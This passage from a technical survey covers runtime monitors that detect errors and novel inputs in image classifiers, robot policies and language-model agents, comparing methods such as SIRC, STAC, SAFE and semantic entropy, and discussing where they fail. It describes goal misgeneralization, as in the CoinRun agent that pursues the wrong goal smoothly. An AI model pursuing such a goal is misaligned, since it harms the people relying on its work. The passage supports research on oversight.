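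That guarantee depends on how good the estimates are. In one version of the method, Narasimhan and colleagues added MSP, as the error term, to an existing novelty score, as the density ratio. One novelty score they used was the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of an image's features, which tends to be lower for novel images. They measured the average penalty on accepted images, counting a novel image three times as heavily as an error on a familiar one. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and house numbers as the novel data, the penalty fell from 0.318 with MSP alone to 0.223 with the combined score. On ImageNet, the combined score with the L1 norm did worse than MSP alone on all eight sets of novel images. With a different novelty score, it beat MSP on five of the eight.

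An earlier method limits this risk. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, wanted to detect more novel inputs without losing MSP's ability to find errors. Their score, Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC), multiplies the two signals. With t(x) as a score that is higher for familiar inputs, SIRC amounts to the penalty

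(1 − MSP) · (1 + e^(−b(t(x) − a))),

and the monitor holds back inputs with a high penalty. Xia and Bouganis set a to three standard deviations below the average of t on familiar data, and b to one divided by the standard deviation. Neither setting requires novel examples.

For a typical familiar input, the second factor is 1 + e^(−3), or about 1.05, so the ranking depends almost entirely on MSP. For an input six standard deviations below the average, the factor is 1 + e^3, or about 21. If both inputs have an MSP of 0.99, their penalties are 0.0105 and 0.21, so the unusual input gets the same penalty as a typical one with an MSP of 0.80.

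Xia and Bouganis tested SIRC on a ResNet-50 network that classified images into 200 ImageNet classes. They set each threshold to accept 95% of the correctly classified images. The version of SIRC they used here combines MSP with a "residual" score, which measures how much of an image's feature vector lies outside the main directions of variation in the familiar data. ViM, a novelty detector, adds the same residual to the energy score.

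| Share of unwanted images accepted | MSP | SIRC | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images the network got wrong | 52% | 52% | 78% |
| Novel images, average of nine sets | 43% | 35% | 38% |
| Random noise | 57% | 11% | 0.3% |
| Unseen classes similar to the known ones | 60% | 60% | 80% |

SIRC detected errors as well as MSP did and accepted fewer novel images on average, though it brought no improvement when the novel classes were similar to the known ones. It was also little affected by a misleading novelty score. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual detected novelty worse than guessing. ViM, which combines the residual with energy, accepted about 30 percentage points more of these frames than energy alone did, while adding the residual to entropy through SIRC raised acceptance by less than one point.

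A score can also look better at detecting novelty because it rates the network's errors on familiar inputs more like correct answers, which makes it a worse monitor. Xia and Bouganis found that this explained energy's advantage over MSP when the novel images were wildlife photographs.

Narasimhan and colleagues and Franc's group both object that SIRC does not have the optimal form. SIRC multiplies its two terms, so an input with an MSP of exactly 1 gets a penalty of zero, however unusual its features are. Under the additive rule, any input can be rejected if its density ratio is large enough. Whether the additive rule performs better in practice depends on how accurately the ratio can be estimated.

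### What familiar data cannot teach

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) prove in *SCOD* that no method can learn the best combined monitor from familiar data alone in every situation. In technical terms, the problem is not "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnable. Given enough familiar examples, a PAC learner would have to come as close as desired to the best monitor, with a probability as high as desired, for every familiar and novel distribution.

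In the example with two normal classes, the right monitor depends on how the novel inputs are distributed. If they are uniformly distributed, the monitor should hold back inputs far from both classes, but if they cluster tightly between the classes, it should let many of those distant inputs through. The familiar data are identical in both cases, so a method that uses only familiar data must produce the same monitor for both, no matter how much of that data it has.

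The theorem concerns the worst case, so a detector can still work well on particular kinds of novelty. But a developer who claims good performance from familiar data alone is assuming something about what novel inputs look like, even if they don't say so.

In the same paper, Franc and colleagues derive a weight that does not contain the novel share. They fix the minimum share of familiar inputs to accept, T, and minimise

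(1 − α) · (error rate among accepted familiar inputs) + α · (share of novel inputs accepted).

The best score is then r(x) + [αT/(1 − α)] · g(x). With α = 0.5 and T = 0.9, the density ratio g(x) has a weight of 0.9. The formula doesn't include the share of inputs that are novel, which is convenient when that share is unknown or keeps changing. However, someone still has to choose α, and that choice should depend on the share if the operator wants to minimise total loss, because accepting 10% of novel inputs matters more when there are thousands of them than when there are three.

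The density ratio itself requires some information about novel inputs. One source is the unlabelled log of inputs that a system receives in use. If a share q of the log is novel, then

p_log(x) / p_fam(x) = (1 − q) + q · g(x).

The developer trains a classifier to tell logged inputs from the original training inputs and uses its probabilities to estimate the left side. Inputs that are much more common in the log than in the training data are likely to be novel. Where only familiar inputs occur, the ratio equals 1 − q, so the developer can calculate the novel share from it. This works only if no part of the novel data has the same distribution as the familiar data. In the two-class example, some novel inputs fall within the familiar classes, so the lowest ratio is 0.9625, which would give a novel share of 3.75% instead of the true 5%.

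Franc and colleagues turned this idea into a method called POSCOD and tested it on ImageNet, using a log in which half of the images were novel. The table shows their combined risk (lower is better) for α = 0.5, averaged over all levels of T.

| Monitor | Unseen classes similar to ImageNet's | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 17.5% | 12.2% |
| SIRC with the best standard novelty score | 17.0% | 9.5% |
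| Weighted sum with the best standard novelty score | 17.4% | 7.0% |
| SIRC with the ratio learned from the log | 14.3% | 10.5% |
| Weighted sum with the ratio learned from the log | 6.4% | 4.4% |

With standard novelty scores, neither the weighted sum nor SIRC was always better. The learned ratio made a far larger difference, and the weighted sum performed much better with it than SIRC did. SIRC did worse partly because of its default settings. When Franc and colleagues used a ratio learned from labelled novel images and tuned both methods on the test data, the risks on the similar classes were 5.9% for the sum and 6.6% for SIRC.

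The log contained novel images from the same collections as the test, which is a generous assumption. Narasimhan and colleagues also trained a monitor on logged data, but varied where the log's novel images came from. The trained monitor was usually the best of those they compared when the images came from the test collection, but simple combinations built from familiar data alone often did better when they came from elsewhere. On house numbers, for example, the average loss was 0.289 for the trained monitor and 0.223 for the sum of MSP and the L1 norm.

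### Two thresholds instead of one sum

A developer who does not trust any single weight can give each score its own threshold. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li and colleagues studied monitors that let an output through only if it passes both a novelty test and an error test.

This rule usually gives nearly the same results as the weighted sum. In the two-class example with 5% novel inputs, suppose the monitor holds back an input if either the expected error or the weighted density ratio exceeds 0.2. It then holds back inputs within 0.35 of zero or beyond ±4.33. Applying the 0.2 threshold to the sum gives the same outer limits but holds back inputs up to 0.41 from zero. At x = 0.38, the expected error is 0.18 and the weighted ratio is 0.04, so neither exceeds 0.2 but their sum does. Two separate thresholds therefore miss inputs that are moderately suspicious in both respects, though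 such inputs are rare in this example.

Li and colleagues propose two measures for such monitors. The first, DS-F1 ("DS" stands for double scoring), builds on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

precision = right answers accepted / all answers accepted,

recall = right answers accepted / all familiar inputs,

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Every accepted novel input lowers the precision. DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves on the test data. The second measure, DS-AURC, extends AURC. Many pairs of thresholds accept the same share of familiar inputs, so for each share DS-AURC takes the pair with the lowest error rate, counting accepted novel inputs as errors. It then averages those rates.

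The table compares MSP alone with MSP and its best partner among about twenty scores.

| Familiar data | Novel data | AURC, MSP alone | DS-AURC, best pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | similar to the familiar images | 20.3% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | very different | 36.8% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet | similar | 24.1% | 22.6% |
| ImageNet | very different | 9.8% | 7.7% |

The second score reduced the average risk by 15% to 21% when the novel images were very different from the familiar ones, but by only 3% to 6% when they were similar. For similar images, better training helped more than the second score did. On CIFAR-100, the network trained with SURE+ had a DS-AURC of 17.3% using MSP alone, which was better than the result for any pair of scores on the standard network.

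The best score to pair with MSP can perform poorly on its own. For images very different from those in CIFAR-100, the best partner was GRAM, which had an AURC of 54.9% when used alone. GRAM can still work well in the pair because MSP detects the errors, and GRAM only has to remove the strangest inputs.

These gains are upper limits, because DS-F1 and DS-AURC both use thresholds chosen with the test answers already known. On either measure, a pair can never do worse than either of its scores alone, because setting the other score's threshold low enough removes its effect. Even a useless second score might appear to help by chance. When Li and colleagues paired MSP with itself, the AURC for very different images on CIFAR-100 still fell from 36.81% to 36.76%. That drop is tiny compared with the gain from GRAM, but it shows that the measure can improve without any new information.

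For a fairer test, Li and colleagues fixed the thresholds beforehand. They chose them using CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the novel data, then applied them to CIFAR-100 with handwritten digits as the novel data.

| Monitor | F1, thresholds set beforehand | F1, thresholds chosen on the test data |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

The pair still beat ReAct by 1.1 points, but using thresholds from the wrong kind of novelty lowered its result by 5.9 points, several times what the second score contributed. These figures come from one network and one change of novel data, so the exact values may not carry over. The result suggests that a developer with limited time should spend some of it checking thresholds against several kinds of novelty, instead of only looking for a better partner score.

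### Measuring a combined monitor

A few confident errors can also decide which method looks best under DS-AURC, a weakness it inherits from AURC. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues compared a confidence score from Deep Gamblers with an entropy score averaged over random variations of the network. The Deep Gamblers classifier was more accurate, and its score was better at ranking errors below right answers. Yet the entropy score had the better AURC, because a handful of the Deep Gamblers classifier's 446 errors were confident ones. Many of the images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC can penalise a monitor for mistakes in the test data.

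AUGRC, their alternative to AURC, avoids this reversal. For right and wrong answers, it equals

(1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2,

where a is the accuracy and AUROC is the value for errors. AUGRC is half the probability that, of two randomly chosen cases, either both are wrong or the wrong one has the higher confidence. Improving the accuracy or the ranking while the other stays the same always lowers it.

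The formula also shows why results from mixed tests are hard to compare. If every novel input counts as an error, a classifier that is right on 90% of familiar inputs has an accuracy of 89.1% when 1% of inputs are novel, and 45% when half are. Even a perfect monitor would have an AUGRC of 0.6% in the first test and 15% in the second. Published figures for combined monitors therefore mean little without the share of novel inputs, and a ranking from a test with half novel inputs may not hold for a system that rarely receives any. Xia and Bouganis found that the ranking of methods changed with this share and with the relative weight given to the two kinds of mistake.

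### Comparing right answers with wrong ones

In all the combined rules above, an accepted novel input counts as a failure. This suits unseen classes but not covariate shift: the agent that refunds the correct sum despite renamed database fields would trigger a costly alarm. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, avoid the problem by dropping the distinction between familiar and novel. Their ideal score is

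s(x) = p_right(x) / p_wrong(x),

where p_right is the density of all inputs that the model gets right, from any source, and p_wrong is the density of those it gets wrong. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong answers for any given share of right answers accepted.

Heng and Soh's ratio is closely related to the combined rule. Suppose holding an input back incurs a loss of c whether it is familiar or novel, and every answer to a novel input is wrong and incurs a loss of 1. Then d = 1 − c, and the combined rule simplifies to holding x back if the total probability of a wrong answer exceeds c. That probability ranks inputs in the same order as the ratio. Under these losses, a perfect error detector for the whole stream of inputs already takes novelty into account. The separate density ratio is needed because ordinary confidence scores estimate the probability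 of error only for familiar inputs.

Heng and Soh estimate their ratio from distances in feature space. One of their scores, Δ-KNN, is log v − log u, where u is the distance from a new input to its nearest neighbours among the training inputs that the model classified correctly, and v is the distance to its nearest neighbours among those it got wrong. Another score, Δ-MDS, makes the same comparison using Mahalanobis distances. They also combine these scores with the gap between the two highest logits.

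They tested the scores on ImageNet mixed with altered versions of it, such as sketches and distorted photographs. One model was CLIP, which matches pictures to written descriptions, and the other was EVA, a conventional classifier. The table shows the average AURC.

| Score | CLIP, seven tests | EVA, four tests |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| SIRC | 14.8% | 5.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 9.8% | 5.6% |
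| Logit gap | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| Δ-KNN | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| Δ-KNN and logit gap | 5.0% | 4.0% |

Storing right and wrong examples separately turned a weak distance score into a strong one, but much of the improvement over MSP came from the logit gap, which needs no stored examples. SIRC, which Xia and Bouganis designed for unseen classes, did worse than MSP. On product reviews, the best combination improved only slightly on MSP, lowering the AURC on shifted data from 13.9% to 13.6%.

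The method needs labelled examples of the model's right and wrong answers, though not many. Δ-KNN with the logit gap did about as well as the logit gap alone when it used 0.1% of the labelled ImageNet images, and better when it used 1%. The shop could collect such examples from refunds that staff had already checked.

Heng and Soh report that their scores also did best in a test with unseen classes. But when an input is very far from all the stored examples, u and v are almost equal, so its Δ-KNN score is close to zero. It then looks less suspicious than an input close to past errors, which gets a negative score. An ordinary nearest-neighbour distance would rank the distant input as the most suspicious, so a monitor that has to catch completely new situations still needs a novelty score alongside the comparison of right and wrong answers.

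## Monitoring a sequence of actions: evidence from robots

An agent takes a sequence of actions, each of which affects the situation it faces next, whereas a classifier gives one answer per input. Robot arms are convenient for studying such sequences because a task takes seconds or minutes and anyone can see whether it succeeded. The robots in these studies mostly learn by imitating human demonstrations. The learned program, called a policy, takes in camera images, plans a short series of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again. One such observation and action is called a step, and the whole sequence is called a trajectory, or run.

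### What changes over a whole run

Several actions may be right at the same moment. A robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, so a policy that divides its probability between the two may be competent. Confidence scores, which work well for classifiers, are therefore less useful for detecting a robot's errors. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) studied vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Some VLAs produce movements as a series of tokens, as a language model produces text, so the closest equivalent of a low MSP is a low probability for one of those tokens. When used to predict whether a run would fail, this score had an AUROC of between 50% and 69% for two models.

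A single mistake may not matter. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a person pulled a towel out of place while two robot arms were folding it, and the arms sometimes recovered and finished the job. But small errors can compound. A gripper that closes too early may knock a cup sideways, leaving the policy to handle a position that no demonstration covered. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes a delivery drone that uses data from slow, cautious flights to learn how others around it behave. If the drone later flies aggressively, it creates situations that those data do not cover.

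Novelty detectors can therefore catch a robot's ordinary errors through their consequences, which they cannot do for a classifier. If a robot drops a cup while attempting a familiar grasp, the sight of the cup on the floor a second later may well be novel, but the detection may come too late to prevent damage.

Training an error detector is harder, because the label "failed" usually arrives only at the end and applies to the whole run. Gu and colleagues gave that label to every step of a failed run, including early steps where nothing had gone wrong. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) marked when each failure began and compared four ways of labelling the steps. Training on the steps before the failure began worked best for early detection. Their explanation is that a detector trained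 on later steps learns what a failed run looks like, rather than what a run looks like shortly before it fails. On unseen tasks, their detector improved on the strongest earlier learned method by up to 30% on a measure of early detection.

### How false alarms add up

If a monitor has a chance p of a false alarm at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

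1 − (1 − p)^n.

| False alarms per step | Runs of 50 steps interrupted | Runs of 500 steps interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.5% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 39.4% |

A detector that performs very well on single inputs can still make a robot unusable by interrupting too many successful runs. To interrupt no more than 5% of successful 50-step runs, the detector needs a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand steps.

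Steps in a real run are not independent. Sinha and colleagues point out that a driving model may learn from shuffled images of many trips in all kinds of weather, while a car on a single trip will probably meet only one kind. If fog triggers the monitor, it will do so throughout a foggy trip and not at all on a clear one. If the false-alarm rate averages 1% per step, the share of 50-step runs with a false alarm could be as low as 1%, if the monitor raises one at every step of the affected runs, or as high as 50%, if no run has more than one. Because the per-step rate does not determine how often the monitor will interrupt a task, developers have to measure interruptions over whole runs.

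Combining evidence from several steps can reduce false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) compared alarms based on the current step alone with alarms based on a sum over recent steps. With the paper's thresholds, the single-step version flagged most of the successful runs. The sum greatly reduced the false alarms and delayed detection only slightly, because one odd image has little effect on the sum unless more follow.

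### Thresholds set on whole successful runs

Conformal calibration is a way of choosing a threshold that limits false alarms over an entire run. The developer records N successful runs, notes the highest score in each and sorts these peaks from lowest to highest. If α is the false-alarm rate the developer will tolerate, the threshold is the k-th peak in the list, with

k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

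With 50 runs and α = 5%, k is 49, so the threshold is the second-highest peak. The peak of a new successful run from the same source is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 places in the ranking, so it exceeds the threshold with a probability of at most 2/51, or 3.9%. This bound holds for any score and for any dependence between the steps of a run.

Limiting false alarms to 5% this way takes at least 19 successful runs. With only ten, the highest threshold the method can set is the highest peak among them, and a new successful run has a 1/11 (9%) chance of exceeding it. Römer and colleagues had ten runs for each of their physical robot tasks, as did Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, so their nominal 5% limits on those tasks are approximate.

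A constant threshold can be a poor fit for a task with easy and difficult phases, so Xu and colleagues use one that changes over time. They compute the average score at each step, μ_t, from one part of the successful runs. They then use the other part to find a margin h such that about 95% of successful runs stay below μ_t + h · s_t at every step. The factor s_t can raise the threshold at steps where scores normally vary more.

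The guarantee covers only successful runs, so a score that is always zero would satisfy it and miss every failure. It also assumes that new runs come from the same source as the calibration runs, so it does not cover a robot that succeeds in a changed kitchen.

Podolinsky and colleagues use failed runs as well, which lets them limit missed failures. Their procedure looks for a threshold at which, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

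false-alarm rate ≤ α and early detection rate ≥ β.

A detection is early if the alarm comes no later than the start of the failure. Both limits held in every experiment in which the procedure could certify a threshold, compared with 57% to 71% for previous detectors. On unseen tasks, the limit on false alarms held in 40% to 86% of such experiments, compared with 0% to 21% for previous detectors. This is a large improvement, but a developer who moves the robot to new tasks can't rely on the stated limit on false alarms.

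### Novelty alarms on runs that succeeded

Sinha and colleagues argue that roboticists should judge novelty by its effect on the whole system. Suppose a drone's vision system fails to detect a distant bird of an unknown breed and a nearby tree. Missing the bird will probably not affect the flight, but missing the tree could cause a crash. A monitor that checks only the vision system's inputs cannot determine which miss is dangerous, because the danger depends on where the drone is going and how fast.

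Agia and colleagues measured how often novelty detectors raise alarms that do not matter in this sense. In one of their simulations, two mobile robots close the lid of a box. The robots' policy succeeded in 91% of runs with familiar boxes and 41% of runs with boxes of unusual sizes and proportions. Several novelty detectors compared features of the robots' observations with those from 50 successful runs. The table gives the results for the unusual boxes.

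| Monitor | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Average time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty, policy's own features | 100% | 100% | 1.6 s |
| Novelty, features from CLIP | 100% | 100% | 8.2 s |
| Action consistency (STAC) | 99% | 7% | 14.7 s |

On unfamiliar boxes, the novelty detectors flagged every successful run. The one that used the policy's own features also flagged the failed runs almost immediately, which suggests that it was reacting to the box rather than to anything the robots did. On familiar boxes, the same detector flagged only 2% of successes but also caught only 25% of failures. As expected of a pure novelty detector, it missed most familiar failures and flagged novel successes.

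STAC, which Agia and colleagues designed, uses the overlap between consecutive plans. At each step it samples many possible plans and measures how much their distribution differs from that of the previous step's plans over the period both cover. If a policy plans to pass an obstacle on the left, it should still plan to do so a moment later. If it keeps switching between left and right, a collision becomes more likely. STAC needs only successful runs for calibration, but because it monitors the robot's behaviour instead of the scene, it raised no alarm on most of the novel successes.

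How well a novelty detector works depends on the task. Agia and colleagues found that one did well when the robot had to push a T-shaped block into position, because unfamiliar states happened to coincide with failure.

Xu and colleagues saw the same problem on physical robots. Their monitor, FAIL-Detect, is trained only on successful runs. Its best score, logpZO, estimates how likely the current observation is under the successful demonstrations. In the unfamiliar tests, the arms had to fold an initially crumpled red towel with a blue spatula beside it, or wipe up a spill with a towel of a new colour. The policy folded the crumpled towel correctly in 58% of 50 runs. But when the threshold was set using only familiar runs, most of the scores they tested performed worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run.

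Using a separate threshold for each changed setting helped. Setting the threshold for the crumpled towel took 17 successful runs, so this is practical for changes that a developer can anticipate. Xu and colleagues also suggest that some alarms were reasonable, because the successful runs in changed settings were often slow and jerky. Whether such an alarm counts as false depends on how good a fold the robot's owner expects.

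Novelty did not always cause this trouble. In simulation, Xu and colleagues moved a camera up by 10 cm in the middle of a run, and the thresholds from familiar runs still worked well. The best score in each simulated setting had a balanced accuracy of about 76% on average. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes passed, so guessing gives 50%. On the physical robots, the figure was 74%. Both figures are somewhat optimistic, because a developer would have to choose a score before seeing the results.

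### Monitors that learn from failed runs

The alternative is to train a detector on labelled successes and failures. Xu and colleagues object that failures are too varied to collect. In the simple task of placing a square nut on a peg, a single policy dropped the nut early or late, failed to pick it up, and left it tilted on the peg in several ways. Collecting failures can also damage the robot. Gu and colleagues reply, in effect, that general-purpose robots constantly receive new instructions, so a monitor that treats everything unfamiliar as a failure would be far too restrictive.

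Their detector, SAFE, is a small network that reads a VLA's internal features at each step and outputs a failure score. When Gu and colleagues plotted the features for one model, failing runs from different tasks fell in the same region, which suggested that a detector could learn a general sign of failure. To test this, they trained SAFE on some tasks and held out others. The table shows the average AUROC for separating failed from successful runs across four combinations of model and simulator.

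| Detector | Tasks seen in training | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 80% | 67% |
| logpZO | 80% | 71% |
| Nearest neighbours (by angle) | 81% | 74% |
| SAFE, simple network | 81% | 78% |
| SAFE, network with memory | 82% | 77% |

The methods performed nearly equally on tasks seen in training but differed on unseen tasks. The gap was clearest in a simulator called SimplerEnv, where the Mahalanobis score fell from 88% to 53% and the simple version of SAFE fell only from 90% to 85%. With another model, nearest neighbours and STAC did better than SAFE on unseen tasks. Each simulator had few unseen tasks, so the averages are less certain than they look.

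Gu and colleagues gave the older methods failed runs too, to make the comparison fair. Each distance score, for example, is the distance to past successes minus the distance to past failures, much like Heng and Soh's comparison of right and wrong answers. The table therefore shows that a small trained network made better use of labelled failures than the distance scores did. Because all the methods had access to failures, the table does not compare novelty detection with error detection or show how much the labels helped.

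A detector trained on labelled failures still depends on familiar conditions. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE under stronger changes, including clutter, new objects and reworded instructions. They then trained and calibrated a second version on runs they had deliberately disturbed, for example by adding irrelevant objects to the scene or paraphrasing the instruction. The table gives the F1 score for detecting failures, averaged over nine threshold settings. π0 and π0-FAST are two related VLAs.

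| Setting | SAFE | With disturbed runs | Alarm on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Physical robot, π0 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Physical robot, π0-FAST | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The disturbed runs improved detection in all four settings. But on the physical robot with π0, even the improved detector scored lower than an alarm that always sounds. Such an alarm gets a high F1 when most runs fail, because F1 doesn't count successful runs that are correctly left unflagged. The detector's score is also an average that includes thresholds nobody would choose. Still, a score of 0.41 means that SAFE missed many failures, raised many false alarms, or both.

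### Failures that look normal

Some policies fail without any sign of trouble. They may put an object down neatly in the wrong place, or stop halfway and stay there. Agia and colleagues created changes that mainly led to such failures. The plans were wrong, but each agreed with the one before, and STAC caught only 44% of the failures.

To remedy this, they added a vision-language model, which received a video of the run so far, a description of the task and the time limit, and judged whether the robot was making progress. The combined monitor, Sentinel, raises an alarm if either part does. It caught 93% of these failures and flagged about 7 percentage points more of the successful runs. On a physical robot that had to push a chair to a table, STAC caught eight of ten failures, the video check caught nine, and Sentinel caught all ten, with one false alarm in ten successful runs. In 2024 the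 vision-language model took an average of 14 seconds to reply, which is tolerable for a robot that has stalled but too slow for one about to hit something.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in a newer monitor, which learns only from successful data. The monitor measures how unusual the policy's features are and how well consecutive plans agree. The paper warns that this monitor can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because both the features and the movements may look normal.

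Goal misgeneralization is a particularly difficult case. After a change of environment, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In a well-known example from the video game CoinRun, an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right learned to run to the right. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end had always happened together in training, so the agent could not learn which of them mattered.

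Such a run is both novel and wrong, so ideally both kinds of detector would flag it. A confidence or consistency score gives little sign of the error, because the agent moves smoothly and decisively. A novelty detector can detect the displaced coin only if its features record where the coin is. The agent's own features may not record this, since the agent could do well in training without it, just as Li and colleagues' network did without telling dogs from cats. A detector trained on failed runs may also miss the error if its examples show dropped objects and missed grasps.

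Comparing the result with the stated task is more promising, because checking whether the agent has the coin does not depend on how confidently it moved. Sentinel's video check takes this approach, but its results are only indirect evidence about goal misgeneralization, because many of the failures in those tests were robots stalling or drifting away. Such failures are easier to see on video than a skilful run to the wrong place.

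### Requiring both alarms or either one

Sentinel and VLA-FAIL raise an alarm when either of their signals triggers one. FIPER, a monitor by Römer and colleagues, stops the robot only if both a novelty score and an action score are high. For the novelty score, FIPER trains a small network to match the outputs of a second, random network on familiar observations. The match is worse on unfamiliar observations, so the error indicates novelty. For the action score, FIPER samples many plans and measures their entropy. Two tight clusters of plans, one to the left of an obstacle and one to the right, have a large variance but a low entropy, so the score stays low when the robot is choosing between good options.

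Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated and two physical tasks, under familiar and changed conditions. The table gives delay as a share of the maximum run length.

| Alarm if | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both are high | conformal, whole run | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| both are high | set separately at each step | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
| either is high | conformal, constant | 93% | 57% | 0.20 |
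| either is high | set separately at each step | 100% | 95% | 0.02 |

Requiring both signals removes many false alarms on novel successes, because the policy's plans tend to stay orderly when it can handle the new situation. But it also means the monitor misses failures in which the policy is confident, however strange the scene is. Römer and colleagues recommend the version in the second row, which has the best balance of accuracy and speed, although its threshold does not carry the conformal guarantee for whole runs and it interrupted about a third of successful runs. They also chose settings such as window length, for both FIPER and its competitors, based on results on the test tasks.

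Adding the novelty score to the action score raised average balanced accuracy only from 74% to 78%. The novelty score alone averaged 67%. Most of the gain came from the chair-pushing task, where each score reached 80% alone and the two together reached 96%.

Seligmann and colleagues found something similar with the "either" rule. On a large simulated benchmark with one VLA, plan consistency alone separated failures from successes better than the combination did, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.96 against 0.94. Feature distance alone scored lowest, at 0.87, but tended to raise alarms earlier. The combination did best on a measure that rewards both precision and speed. The better single signal varied among their six physical tasks, so a developer who does not yet know how a robot will fail has a good reason to use both.

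### Early warning or stopwatch

A robot stops when it succeeds, but when it fails it often keeps trying until time runs out. A monitor can therefore flag failed runs because they last longer, without detecting anything wrong in them. STAC adds up its inconsistency scores over the run, and its threshold is close to the highest total among successful runs. Suppose a successful run takes 150 steps and gains one point per step. If the threshold is 160, a failing run that gains points at the same rate will cross it soon after step 160, only because it is still going.

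*EgoOddball* (2026) examined 25 sets of runs released with Sentinel, FIPER and SAFE, and calculated how well run length alone could separate failures from successes. The highest score possible from run length alone was at least 0.76 in 21 of the sets, where 1 is perfect separation. In the chair-pushing runs, every failure lasted longer than every success. High detection rates on such data do not show that a monitor would have warned anyone in time.

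The delays that Xu and colleagues measured also support this. Successful runs of the task with the square nut took 151 steps on average, but STAC's average alarm came at step 352. When they replaced its constant threshold with one that changes over time, the average alarm came at step 119 and accuracy improved. Römer and colleagues likewise found that summing scores over the whole run detected failures late, and mostly because failed runs were longer, so their method sums only the scores from recent steps.

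Even an alarm that comes before the failure can be hard to interpret. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) compared two monitors of a policy's internal features on two sets of simulated tasks. The faster monitor raised 29% to 38% of its alarms before the failure began, and the other raised 7% to 21%. These early alarms may have been responses to real signs of trouble, or false alarms in runs that later failed for another reason. On a physical robot, the study's monitor had an AUROC of 84%, but there were so few attempts that the uncertainty range was 64% to 100%. Its false-alarm rate of 13% corresponds to one false alarm in eight successful attempts.

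*RESCUE* (2026) tested whether alarms came early enough to prevent failure by restoring saved states from 1,562 VLA runs and continuing them in 128,340 different ways. Whether a run could still be saved depended on the intervention available, so the same alarm may be early enough for a human operator to take over but too late for an automatic retry. Some monitors with good detection and timing scores still did more harm than good once the study counted false alarms and the drawbacks of intervening.

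## Confident mistakes and unfamiliar tasks in language-model agents

A language-model agent also works in steps, in its case text and tool calls, but a failed run can end in a fluent answer that looks just like the answer from a successful run. The signals used to detect its errors closely resemble a classifier's confidence, while detecting novelty first requires deciding what counts as familiar.

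### Novel compared with what

Researchers who test image classifiers know which pictures a network was trained on. The operator of a language-model agent cannot check whether a request resembles anything in the model's training text, because that text is vast and developers rarely disclose it. A shop's first request to cancel a subscription is new to the shop, whose tests and past orders never covered it, but it is probably not new to the model, whose training text will have included many pages about cancelling subscriptions.

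An operator can look for unfamiliar cases by comparing new ones with its records of past requests, tools the agent has used, and runs that ended well. A list of previously used tools is enough to detect a call to a new one. Requests and runs vary too much for a list, so a monitor has to measure how much a new one differs from those on record.

Under this definition, novelty depends on the deployment as well as the input. If the shop replaces its agent's model, the new model words its steps differently, so even its healthy runs may look novel compared with recordings of the old model's runs.

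### Four signals of error

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and compute a probability for each one. A monitor can average these probabilities over an answer or use the lowest. Suppose an agent's call to a refund tool has 50 tokens, of which 49 have a probability of 0.99 and the first digit of the amount has a probability of 0.5. The geometric mean is 0.98, which looks safe, but the minimum of 0.5 reveals the doubtful digit. The minimum can also cause false alarms, because a token can have a low probability when there are two ways to word the same thing.

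Semantic entropy gets around differences in wording. As Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the monitor compares the meanings of several answers to the same question. It puts answers that imply each other into one group and computes

SE = −Σ_c p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the share of the probability in group c. If six of ten sampled answers propose a refund of $60 and four propose $40, the semantic entropy is 0.67. If all ten propose $60, it is zero, whether or not $60 is correct. For an agent, the samples have to be proposals, because ten executed refunds would cost the shop money.

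Stated confidence is simpler to obtain. The agent, or a second copy of the same model, gives a number for how likely the agent is to succeed. This works even if the model's provider does not release token probabilities.

A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text. In its simplest form, the probability of an error is

σ(w · h + b),

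where h is the list of activations at the last token and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The developer fits w and b to past answers with known outcomes. A probe therefore needs both labels and access to the inside of the model.

### Errors that the model repeats

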